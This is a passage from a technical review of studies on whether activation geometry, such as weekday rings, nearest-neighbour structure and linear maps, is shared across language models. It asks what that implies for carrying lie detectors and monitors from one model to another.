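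predicted target shift of *w* = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ × (target shift of *j*) / Σⱼ |*s*ⱼ|

Here *s*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between the shifts of *w* and *j* in the source model. The method uses only these similarities from the source, not its activation values. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, the method predicted the relative sizes and directions of the shifts better than chance in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers shuffled the similarities, the predictions became almost useless.

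However, the 23 models aren't 23 independent tests, because the three Ministral models are pruned and retrained versions of a larger Mistral model, and all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. Hu and colleagues also compared relations between words without fitting curves to any concept. They found that these relations recur widely, as we would expect if claim 2 were true, but models without any manifolds could pass the same tests.

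| Study | Language models | Families | What it compares between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 3 | Whether circles appear |
| Modell and colleagues (distance tests) | GPT-2 small, one OpenAI embedding model | 2 | Nothing, as each concept is tested in one model |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | Nothing |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 1 | Nothing across families |
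| Gupta and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 XL | 3 | Order of the days, response to small pushes |
| Hu and colleagues | 23 | 6 | Relations between words |

### A ring or seven separate points

A computer can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so the curve alone doesn't show that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents anything in the model. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that such points do. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" to a day moved its activation towards the day before, and adding "very late" moved it towards the day after, so the ring might represent time continuously.

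Gupta and colleagues tested this with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same kind of movement, but never by more than 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations by about as much. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring. When the researchers pushed the activation for Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size outside the plane, along the direction separating early from late, changed it by between one and two hours, so Llama does represent the time of day, but not on the ring.

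When prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" made the day more uncertain, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than along it. This suggests that positions between days do not represent uncertainty about which day is meant.

The smooth results from manifold steering also depended on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama along the ring at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, the outputs changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the outputs barely changed near each day and then changed rapidly between days. Small pushes to the layer-2 activation had the least effect at the seven days. This pattern appeared in all three models, though in GPT-2 XL mainly for pushes along the ring. It suggests seven stable states, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the model's scores for the weekday words account for much of the pattern,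 and researchers don't yet fully understand why activations have such stable regions.

This result limits claim 1 without refuting it. Under Modell and colleagues' theory, a concept with seven values should give seven points, and a curve should appear only if the values are continuous. Weekday names are therefore a poor example of a continuous manifold, even though their circle is well known. Ages, years and character counts are better candidates because they have many more values, but Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays. The objection may not apply to a tool that relies on the order of the days, but it does apply to one that treats the gaps between them as meaningful.

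Gupta and colleagues also looked at weekday names in ordinary web text, where the points were much less tidy. With the ring's radius set to 1, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65, while adjacent days were 0.90 apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared. Before that correction, a Monday's nearest neighbour could easily be a Tuesday from a similar sentence. Tools that rely on neighbours in raw activations therefore pick up context as well as the concept.

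### Fragments and breaks

The argument that led Engels and colleagues to the circles also explains why sparse autoencoders break up manifolds. If many entries each cover a short stretch of a curve, a person reading their labels one at a time sees only fragments of it, as with the 23 entries that covered the "-ore" rhymes. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for much of feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several entries.

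Fragments are compatible with claim 1, since the curve may be intact in the activations even if the dictionary splits it up. But they make claim 2 harder to test, because autoencoders trained on two models might split the same curve in different places, and matching entries one by one could then miss a shape that both models share. Regrouping the entries, as Engels and colleagues did, helps, but someone still has to recognise the resulting shape, which might be harder for a curve representing deception than for a circle in calendar order.

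The tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* are a more direct challenge, though they don't rule out curves that represent single concepts. Researchers who found such curves mostly looked at concepts whose order they already knew, such as weekdays and ages, so their results give little reason to expect a smooth curve for an arbitrary concept.

### Shared data as an explanation

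Models might share shapes because they learn from similar text. Wurgaft and colleagues cite work by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues (both 2026) showing that the statistics of training data reflect the similarity between days of the week, and that these statistics shape the activations.

Hu and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation. Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word one fixed vector, based on which words occur near it. If simple co-occurrence explained the agreement between language models, they should agree with these vectors about as well as with one another. They agreed with one another much more, and scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement, so simple co-occurrence is not enough to explain it. But a language model learns far more from text than which words occur together, and two models could learn the same richer patterns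 from the same web pages.

Some geometry does form independently of the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a long list of words produced by a random walk on the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid, which the model could only have learned from the prompt. The statistics of the text still affected the sheet's shape, which was distorted because the walk visited the inner points more often than the edges.

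Hu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were more similar to their reference model, Qwen2.5-32B, in how context shifts words (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was weaker, at 0.31, and not statistically significant. Capable models may be converging on one geometry, or they may have learned from similar high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say they can't rule out the second explanation. If shared data is the cause, the shapes would be just as useful between models trained on similar text, but they could not be expected to recur as widely. Separating the two explanations would take models of similar ability trained on deliberately different text, and none of these studies compares such models.

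## The view that models converge on neighbours, not distances

Hu and colleagues found that models with higher test scores resembled their reference model more closely. This fits the broader claim that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable. Researchers disagree about what capable models come to share. Claim 3 is based on Gröger and colleagues' view that neighbours become more similar across such models but distances do not.

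### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a paper by researchers at MIT, named the broader claim that networks trained on images and networks trained on text approach the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Images and text are like two sets of shadows of the same world.

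The MIT researchers first compared 78 image models. Those that did well on many visual tasks had similar neighbours, while the weaker ones varied more. The researchers then compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, and counting each picture and its caption as one input. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models. But the score for shared neighbours reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

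They suggest three causes. A model that has to perform many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, larger models are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also analyse an idealised case, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would suggest:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

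If *a* and *b* each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they appear together in 4 per cent, their PMI is log 4. The MIT researchers show that a network trained to recognise which observations occur together can learn activations whose inner products equal the PMI plus a constant. If pictures and text both recorded every event without loss, the PMI would be the same for both, and so would the inner products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels in ‖*u* − *v*‖² = *u*·*u* + *v*·*v* − 2*u*·*v*, so all distances would match too.

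The idealised theory therefore predicts that models share distances as well as neighbours. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which would weaken the match. The neighbour scores rose when the researchers used more detailed captions.

### How width and depth inflate the scores

Maria Brbić, one of Gröger's co-authors, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that their work began with the question of why two random, untrained models get a similarity score above zero when they have learned nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues found two causes, both of which raise scores more for large models.

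One is width, the number of entries in an activation. CKA compares two tables of inner products, and each table includes every input's inner product with itself. When activations have far more entries than there are inputs, random activations are almost at right angles to one another. Inner products between different inputs are then close to zero, while those of inputs with themselves are large. Any two such tables look alike, even if the models are unrelated. For *n* inputs and random activations with *d* independent entries of equal variance, the result works out at about

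chance CKA ≈ *d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 inputs, the formula gives a chance level of 0.11 for activations with 128 entries and 0.80 for activations with 4,096. When *d* is much smaller than *n*, the formula is close to *d*/*n*, the rate that Gröger and colleagues derive. Activations in trained networks vary mostly along fewer directions than they have entries, so their chance level should be lower, but it still rises with width. Among image models of the same family, tested on the same 1,024 pictures, the correction for chance correlated at 0.88 with the two models' combined width. Gröger and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA of two partly similar models can approach 1 as the models get wider, whatever the true value.

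The neighbour score has a chance level too, but width doesn't affect it. If model B's list is unrelated to model A's, each of A's *k* neighbours has a *k* in *n* − 1 chance of being on it, so the average overlap is

chance neighbour score = *k* / (*n* − 1)

With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01.

Depth matters because researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond. They compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match. If chance scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the expected highest of *M* scores is at most

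μ + *C*σ√(log *M*)

where *C* is a constant. This grows slowly, but deeper models are usually wider as well, so the two effects add up.

### Correcting the scores by shuffling

The remedy is to measure the chance level directly. A researcher shuffles the rows of model B's table, so that model A's activation for one text is paired with model B's activation for another. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence between the models but leaves the width, the number of inputs and the layout of each model's points unchanged. The researcher recomputes the score, then repeats the procedure *K* times with new shuffles.

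Next, the researcher sorts the *K* shuffled scores together with the real score *s*, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position 0.95 × (*K* + 1), rounded up. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

calibrated score = max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

For example, take *K* = 19, so that τ is the 19th of 20 scores. If the real score is higher than all the shuffled ones, τ is the highest shuffled score. These invented numbers show what the correction does:

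| Comparison | Real score | Highest shuffled score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, two small models | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CKA, two large models | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour score, two large models | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.14 |

The large models look much more alike than the small ones on raw CKA scores. Calibration removes this difference but hardly changes the neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues use 200 to 500 shuffles for the calibration.

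To correct for depth, the researcher applies the same shuffle to all of model B's layers, recomputes every comparison between layers and records the highest score. The researcher repeats this with different shuffles and sets the threshold from the recorded scores. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best doesn't work, because the selection still favours pairs that score high by chance.

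If two models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset contains groups of related items, such as several captions for one event, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

### The trend that survives

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. They paired each of 12 language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, with each of 17 image models, which gave 204 model pairs. For each model pair they took the best score over all layers, and the main neighbour test used *k* = 10. They measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' ranking by capability.

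| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Debiased CKA leaves out each input's comparison with itself, which already removes the effect of width. Its correlation still fell from 0.65 to about zero, which suggests that choosing the best layers had produced much of the trend.

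Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global similarity "largely disappears". This describes debiased CKA well, but linear CKA still shows a weaker trend, with a correlation of 0.45. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both the global and the neighbour scores. So image and language models share some global geometry, but after calibration there is little sign that they share more of it as they improve. We cannot directly compare the levels of global and neighbour agreement, because a CKA of 0.2 and a neighbour score of 0.2 measure different things. Claim 3 is about the level of agreement, but the table supports only a narrower claim about the trend, that agreement on neighbours grows with capability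 more reliably than global agreement does.

A further test looked at distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues replaced the inner products in CKA with a measure of closeness that fades with distance:

closeness = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. At σ = 0.1, two activations 0.1 apart have a closeness of 0.61, two that are 0.3 apart have 0.01, and any much further apart have almost 0. The score at this bandwidth therefore depends on the exact distances between very close inputs. Raw scores were near 1, because each input was close to itself and to hardly anything else. After calibration they fell to about 0, and for most pairs of models they were no higher than chance could explain. With broader bandwidths the models agreed, but the agreement levelled off among the more capable ones.

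This is the main evidence that models share neighbours without sharing local distances. But the narrow score could be at chance level simply because few inputs lie within a few tenths of each other, which leaves it almost nothing to compare. A more direct test would be a score like the one used by You and colleagues, which weights each shared neighbour by how well its distances match.

The pattern also appeared with video. Gröger and colleagues compared the same language models with four sizes of the video model VideoMAE on 1,024 captioned clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. The neighbour score rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video models. It stayed low for the two smaller ones however good the language model was, so the weaker model of a pair seems to limit the agreement.

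### What might explain shared neighbours

Gröger and colleagues named their conclusion after Aristotle, Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours. According to EPFL, the MIT researchers responded constructively when they saw the findings before publication. Gröger and colleagues say the key open question is why neighbours converge when global geometry doesn't.

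EPFL's example of shared neighbourhoods is that cars cluster near other cars and animals near other animals. Koepke and colleagues argue that models share only groupings this broad, and test this by searching for neighbours in much larger galleries. Gallery size affects the score whether or not they are right, so *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) favours a measure called Information Imbalance. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in one model and checks how high that neighbour ranks among the input's neighbours in the other. The result is 0 if the models match perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated.

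The same paper investigates the cause using artificial languages that share higher-level rules but differ in lower-level ones. The languages are simple enough that the researchers can calculate what a perfect next-token predictor would compute, then compare this with small transformers trained on these languages.

*Reality and Practice*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that models converge but rejects the Platonic interpretation. The mathematics compares only relations between inputs, and in the idealised theory the models converge on a statistic of what occurs together in the data. Neither requires an ideal reality behind the data. The paper draws instead on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category may resemble one another in overlapping ways without any one feature common to all. On this reading, images and text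 match because people use words and pictures together in a physical world. The shared geometry would then reflect current practice and could change with it. Both readings predict agreement between models trained on today's data, so the scores in the table can't show which is right.

### Neighbour scores between language models

An image model and a language model process different inputs. Someone moving a safety tool between models would usually have two language models, which process the same text and were trained on similar data. As we would expect, their neighbours match much better.

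*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. It ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the activation at the last token and found each text's ten nearest neighbours by angle. For one text, an announcement about an ice-climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none.

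For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths had more similar neighbours than layers at different depths, and the pattern was statistically significant. A tool that relies on neighbours therefore has to use a layer at a similar relative depth in the target model.

The ice-climbing example also shows that models can agree on neighbours for trivial reasons. Many of the texts near it at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such common feature at the later layers, though there may be one. Two models could agree closely on neighbours like those at the earlier layers without agreeing on anything a monitor needs to detect.

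How closely models agree on neighbours varies widely with the language of the text. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) compares 104 models using minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. Each item's neighbours were the nearest 1 per cent of the other items, so chance would give a score of about 0.01. The average score was 0.471 for English, 0.414 for Chinese and 0.139 for Russian. On the Chinese items, models trained mainly on English formed one cluster, and most of the bilingual and multilingual models formed another. The datasets also differ in content, so language may not explain the whole gap. But the clusters suggest that two models agree best in languages both have learned well, and that a high score in English may be weak evidence about a monitor that also has to read Russian.

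Neighbours can also match across different designs. A state-space model processes text by updating a running summary, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier token. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares the two designs on 10,000 tokens of web text, with *k* = 10, and reports high overlap at corresponding depths. The inputs were single tokens, so some of the overlap could come from repeated words, which most models would place close together. *Aligned at the Start* (2024) reports some agreement even before the first layer, with neighbour overlaps mostly above 0.5 between the token embeddings of models with similar sizes but different architectures.

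None of these scores shows that language models agree better on neighbours than on distances. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) found strong global agreement among 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow averaged a model's activations over text snippets ending in that word. Debiased CKA averaged 0.76 in late layers across 207 pairs of models from different families. Unrelated models would score about 0, so width can't explain the result. Depth can't either, because they compared layers at a fixed relative depth instead of searching for the best match. Averaging over snippets removes much of the effect of context, which may make the models look more alike than they would on single texts. Even so, pairs of language models clearly share a good deal of global geometry, so "neighbours, not distances"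 is too strong a summary for them.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found that distances between neighbouring texts matched less closely across models than distances overall. They compared 16 language models using RSA, the rank correlation of distances. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts. They then kept only pairs in which one text was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. The correlation was about 0.10 when a neighbourhood was 0.5 per cent of the texts, and about 0.31 when it was 20 per cent.

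The low figure indicates less disagreement between the models than it seems to. For unrelated models, ordinary RSA is about 0, but the local version is negative, because a pair chosen for being close in one model is usually further apart in the other. With random distances and very small neighbourhoods, it is about −0.6. Wu and Khosla saw the same pattern with weights that fade smoothly with distance in both models, which avoids this problem. The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference, although a correlation often falls when it covers a narrower range of distances.

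Two models can also have a low local correlation and a high neighbour score, because they might list the same ten neighbours for a text but rank them differently by distance. Wu and Khosla add that they measured how much pairs of models agree, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked how agreement changes as models improve, so the two findings don't conflict.

Wu and Khosla also tested which differences in meaning affect the agreement. They compared one model's distances between the original sentences with the other model's distances between original and altered sentences. The correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when the alteration added or removed a negation, but it barely changed when the alteration swapped roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". For sentences like these, the agreement depends mostly on the words the sentences share. Two models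 can therefore score well even if they don't distinguish who advised whom in the same way, and a monitor for threats or deception might depend on that kind of distinction.

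## The objection that only coarse categories are shared

The evidence for claim 3 relies heavily on lists of ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues argue in an April 2026 paper, later revised, that such lists test only whether models share rough categories. Their objection is about comparisons between image models and language models, and one of their own control experiments suggests that it applies much less to comparisons between two language models.

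### Ten neighbours among 1,024 items

In a small, varied gallery, an input's nearest neighbour may have little to do with the input. One caption in the Wikipedia data is "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", a Dutch island. Among 1,024 captions, its ten nearest neighbours in the language model OpenLLaMA included a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain and a street in Vienna. Among a million captions, they were other places on the island and lighthouses elsewhere. The average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.50 in the small gallery to 0.76 in the large one.

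Two models can therefore agree on a neighbour simply because the gallery contains nothing closer. A larger gallery gives them more ways to differ. For a photograph of the rear of a Volvo S80, the nearest caption among a million described the front of the same car. An image model might instead put the photograph closest to a different car seen from behind, so the models would disagree even though both neighbours are sensible.

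Similarly, if two maps of a country each have errors of about a kilometre, they will usually agree on which town is nearest to a given town but often disagree on which house is nearest to a given house. Agreement about towns shows only that the maps match to within the distance between towns. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1 per cent of the gallery, so the equivalent list in a gallery of a million would have about 10,000 entries.

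### Larger galleries

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger galleries. The largest had 15 million captioned pictures from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. The researchers removed duplicates first, because two copies of one picture would match trivially. These are the scores for OpenLLaMA and the image model DINOv2, with the chance level worked out from the formula *k*/(*n* − 1):

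| Gallery | Score, *k* = 10 | Chance level, *k* = 10 | Score, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.01 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 0.001 |

At *k* = 1, the two models agreed on the nearest neighbour for about 59 of the 1,024 queries in the small gallery and for about one in the large gallery. The scores in the large gallery were still thousands of times higher than chance, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels. When the researchers instead set *k* to one hundredth of the gallery's size, the score stayed about the same as the gallery grew.

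The fall at fixed *k* doesn't seem to depend on the details of the method. It also appeared with other image and language models, with layers chosen separately for each gallery, and after calibration by shuffling. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 480 words raised the scores but didn't stop the fall. Scores also fell for video and audio, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

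Gallery size also affects whether better language models share more neighbours with DINOv2. With a million items, they no longer did at *k* = 10, but they did at *k* = 10,000. So the agreement that grows with capability seems to be about which items are in the nearest 1 per cent. However, every model scored close to zero at *k* = 10 in the large gallery, so a trend there would be hard to detect.

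### Newer language models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* predicted that as language models improved, they would agree more with image models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 19 language models from the original study and 36 newer ones, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They fitted a straight line to the original models' neighbour scores and test results, then used it to predict the newer models' neighbour scores. An *R*² of 0 means the predictions were no more accurate than using the newer models' average score, and a negative value means they were less accurate.

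On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, *R*² was between −1.75 and −0.58, because the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, it was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued there. But when base models and models with further training were analysed separately, the old line did not fit either group on any of the six tests.

The language models improved in this comparison while the image models stayed the same. Agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but DINOv2 could still be limiting it, as the smaller video models seemed to do in the tests by Gröger and colleagues. This experiment can't show whether agreement would keep rising if both kinds of model improved together.

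### Several captions for one picture

In the original comparison, every picture had exactly one caption. Real pictures can have many correct descriptions, and one description can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues therefore used a dataset with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. As they added pictures, the *k* = 10 score fell from 0.119 to 0.012. With 11 generated captions for each picture, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

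The score itself causes the fall, so the fall isn't strong evidence against shared neighbours. Once there are 12 pictures for a prompt, a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the other pictures from that prompt. The language model has only one entry for the prompt, so its neighbours have to come from other prompts. This problem doesn't arise between two language models given the same texts. CKA, which compares all pairs of inputs, hardly changed on the same activations, staying between 0.63 and 0.66 as pictures were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 with extra captions. The first version of the paper left open whether the models or the score caused the fall, and the revised version attributes it to the score.

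### Agreement inside a category

The larger galleries show that fine agreement is missing, but not how coarse the remaining agreement is. To find out, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes.

In the first version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues took one picture from each class as a query and looked for its nearest neighbour among 49 other pictures from every class. The language model, OpenLLaMA, was given long descriptions of the pictures. The nearest neighbour came from the correct class for 46.1 per cent of queries in DINOv2 and 58.0 per cent in OpenLLaMA, but the two models had the same nearest neighbour for only about 11 per cent of queries. Koepke and colleagues concluded that each model organises the pictures within a class in its own way.

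Yet 11 per cent is more than shared classes alone would produce. If the models agreed on classes but their choices within a class were unrelated, they would pick the same picture about once in every 49 queries where both found the right class, or in less than 1 per cent of all queries. Some of the 11 per cent may be near-duplicates, and in some cases both models picked the same picture from a wrong class, such as a library for a bookshop. Even so, the models probably share some structure finer than ImageNet's classes.

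The revised version replaces this test with RSA, the rank correlation of distances. It takes the agreement between pairs of image models as the standard for what is achievable. The table gives the agreement between image and language models as a percentage of that standard.

| What the score compares | Percentage of the agreement between image models |
|---|---|
| CKA, all pictures | 83–92 |
| RSA, all pictures | 51–58 |
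| RSA, averages of the 1,000 classes | 84 (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest image pair) |
| RSA, pictures within one class | 77–85 |

Koepke and colleagues read these results as agreement on the coarse layout and disagreement on the fine structure. The gap between CKA and RSA over all pictures supports this reading, because CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most. The last two rows fit it less well, because image and language models agree about as well within a class as between classes, relative to what image models achieve. This comparison is rough, since the best layers may differ from one score to another, but it doesn't suggest that agreement is limited to categories.

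A further test gives the objection better support. The researchers rebuilt the activations of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA from only their main directions of variation. With three directions, the RSA between the two models was 0.75, and with all directions it fell to 0.55. For two image models or two language models, the fall was at most 0.02. The extra directions can't be just noise, because models of the same kind share them. Image and language models evidently share a few broad directions and differ in much of the rest.

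### What "local" means

Gröger and colleagues call agreement on ten neighbours local because the score leaves out everything beyond those ten. Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because those ten make up 1 per cent of the gallery. Both descriptions are correct. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* argues that most disputes in this field, like this one, are over which level of similarity counts as "the same" rather than over the facts.

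The objection also raises the factual question of whether the neighbour agreement that survived calibration differs from the global agreement whose trend faded. If ten neighbours among 1,024 items measure only coarse overlap, the two might be measures of the same thing. The main text of Gröger and colleagues' conference paper doesn't discuss this objection, but its appendices contain relevant results.

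Some findings support this objection. Gröger and colleagues varied *k* from 10 to 100 with about 1,000 items, so even their shortest neighbour lists covered about 1 per cent of the items. Calibration also left some global agreement in place and mainly removed its growth with model capability.

However, if the neighbour score and CKA measured the same overlap, they should show similar trends. After calibration, the neighbour score still rose clearly with capability, while CKA rose weakly or not at all. The neighbour trend was also slightly weaker at *k* = 100 than at *k* = 10, even though the longer lists are coarser. Something about the nearest 1 per cent improves with capability, and the broad layout doesn't reflect it.

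One explanation would fit both sets of results. Even weak language models may already share with image models the few broad directions that dominate CKA, which would leave the score little room to rise as language models improve. Which items fall in the nearest 1 per cent depends on more directions, and stronger language models may match image models better on those. Neither kind of agreement would extend to the exact nearest neighbour in a gallery of millions. If this is right, the agreement Gröger and colleagues measured between images and text is finer than coarse categories but not fine enough to be called local.

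### Two language models in a large gallery

A neighbour score could fall in large galleries because the task gets harder for any two models. Koepke and colleagues checked this by comparing models of the same kind. OpenLLaMA's versions with 3 and 13 billion parameters had the same nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of queries, whether the gallery had 1,024 items or a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on 35 to 45 per cent. DINOv2 and CLIP, an image model trained by a different method, agreed less often, but their score was also fairly stable. None of these scores fell by more than half, while the score between images and text fell about fiftyfold at *k* = 1.

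This is the paper's most important result for anyone moving a tool between language models. It shows that two language models can agree on exact neighbours even among a million candidates, so the objection doesn't hold for all neural networks. But the two OpenLLaMA models belong to one family, and Koepke and colleagues didn't repeat the test with language models from different families. Based on the comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP, a reasonable guess is that such a pair would score lower but remain stable.

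Another result does cover different families. Six language models processed the long descriptions of the ImageNet pictures, and their rankings of distances within each class had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Agreement on the order of distances goes beyond a shared list of neighbours, and these correlations are far higher than the 0.53 that Wu and Khosla found over all pairs of texts.

The method may explain much of this difference. Koepke and colleagues averaged each model's activations over all the tokens in a text and searched for the best-matching layers. An average over hundreds of tokens probably reflects which words the text contains, and both models read the same words. Text length matters too. On the 1,024 Wikipedia items, language models agreed at 0.92 to 0.99 on long descriptions, but agreement for one pair from different families fell to 0.75 on the original short captions.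 The agreement found for long descriptions may not hold for a monitor that reads the last token of a short message.

### A lie and an honest mistake

None of these experiments involved lies, so any conclusion about lie detectors is an inference. Suppose a dealer tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident. In one story he knows this is false, and in another he believes it because the previous owner deceived him. The two stories may have the same topic and almost the same words, differing only in what the dealer believes.

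A gallery of a million texts might include 2,000 stories like these, half of them lies and half mistakes. A list of the nearest 1 per cent has 10,000 entries, which is enough room for all the other stories. Two models could then have identical lists for every story even if one separates the lies from the mistakes and the other mixes them. At *k* = 10 the lists would differ, because a lie's neighbours would mostly be other lies in the first model, while about half would be mistakes in the second.

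Scores in the ImageNet tests depended on what the gallery contained. Pairs of image models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 at *k* = 10 when the gallery had one picture per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 when it had twenty. With twenty, each model can fill its list of ten neighbours with pictures from the query's class. Two models that chose ten of the other nineteen at random would share about half of them. A high score on ordinary web text could likewise come mostly from shared topics.

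A more informative test for a lie detector would use many matched pairs of lies and mistakes, with *k* well below the number of stories of each kind. It would also check that the neighbours of a lie are mostly lies. Otherwise two models could agree perfectly by both grouping the stories by wording. Similarly, the models that Wu and Khosla tested depended on shared words when sentences swapped roles.

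A linear probe for lies might still transfer between two models that failed such a test, because the direction it reads may contribute so little to the distances between texts that it hardly affects which ones are neighbours.

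## The view that activation values carry over after a linear map

According to the rival view, activation values carry over between models, so an affine map fitted on ordinary text can move a lie detector's direction to another model without any examples of lies.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect this. They suppose that models trained on the same data build their activations from a common set of features. If *f* lists how strongly each feature is present in an input, then *h*ᴬ = *W*ᴬ*f* in one model and *h*ᴮ = *W*ᴮ*f* in the other. If some matrix *V* undoes *W*ᴬ, then *f* = *Vh*ᴬ, and so

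*h*ᴮ = *W*ᴮ*Vh*ᴬ

A single matrix, *W*ᴮ*V*, then converts every activation. But if the source activation has fewer entries than there are features, no *V* can recover every feature, so a map from a small model to a large one should lose information.

How much a linear map must change the activations depends on how the models are related. Versions of one model start from the same weights and often need no map. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the base model's probe still works in its successors, although the direction it detects has rotated. Models of different sizes within a family usually have the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and similar training data, but different widths. Models from different families may share none of these, and they are the hardest test.

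### Fitting a map and checking it

Fitting starts from paired activations, one from each model for every text, as the similarity scores do. Ridge regression then finds the matrix *M* and the fixed vector *b* that minimise

Σ ‖*h*ᴮ − *Mh*ᴬ − *b*‖² + α‖*M*‖²

The sum is the squared error over all the texts. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the map could fit chance patterns in the sample. If the source activation has 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3.1 8B, each entry of the target needs 4,096 weights. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts, but these came from only 6,400 sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half.

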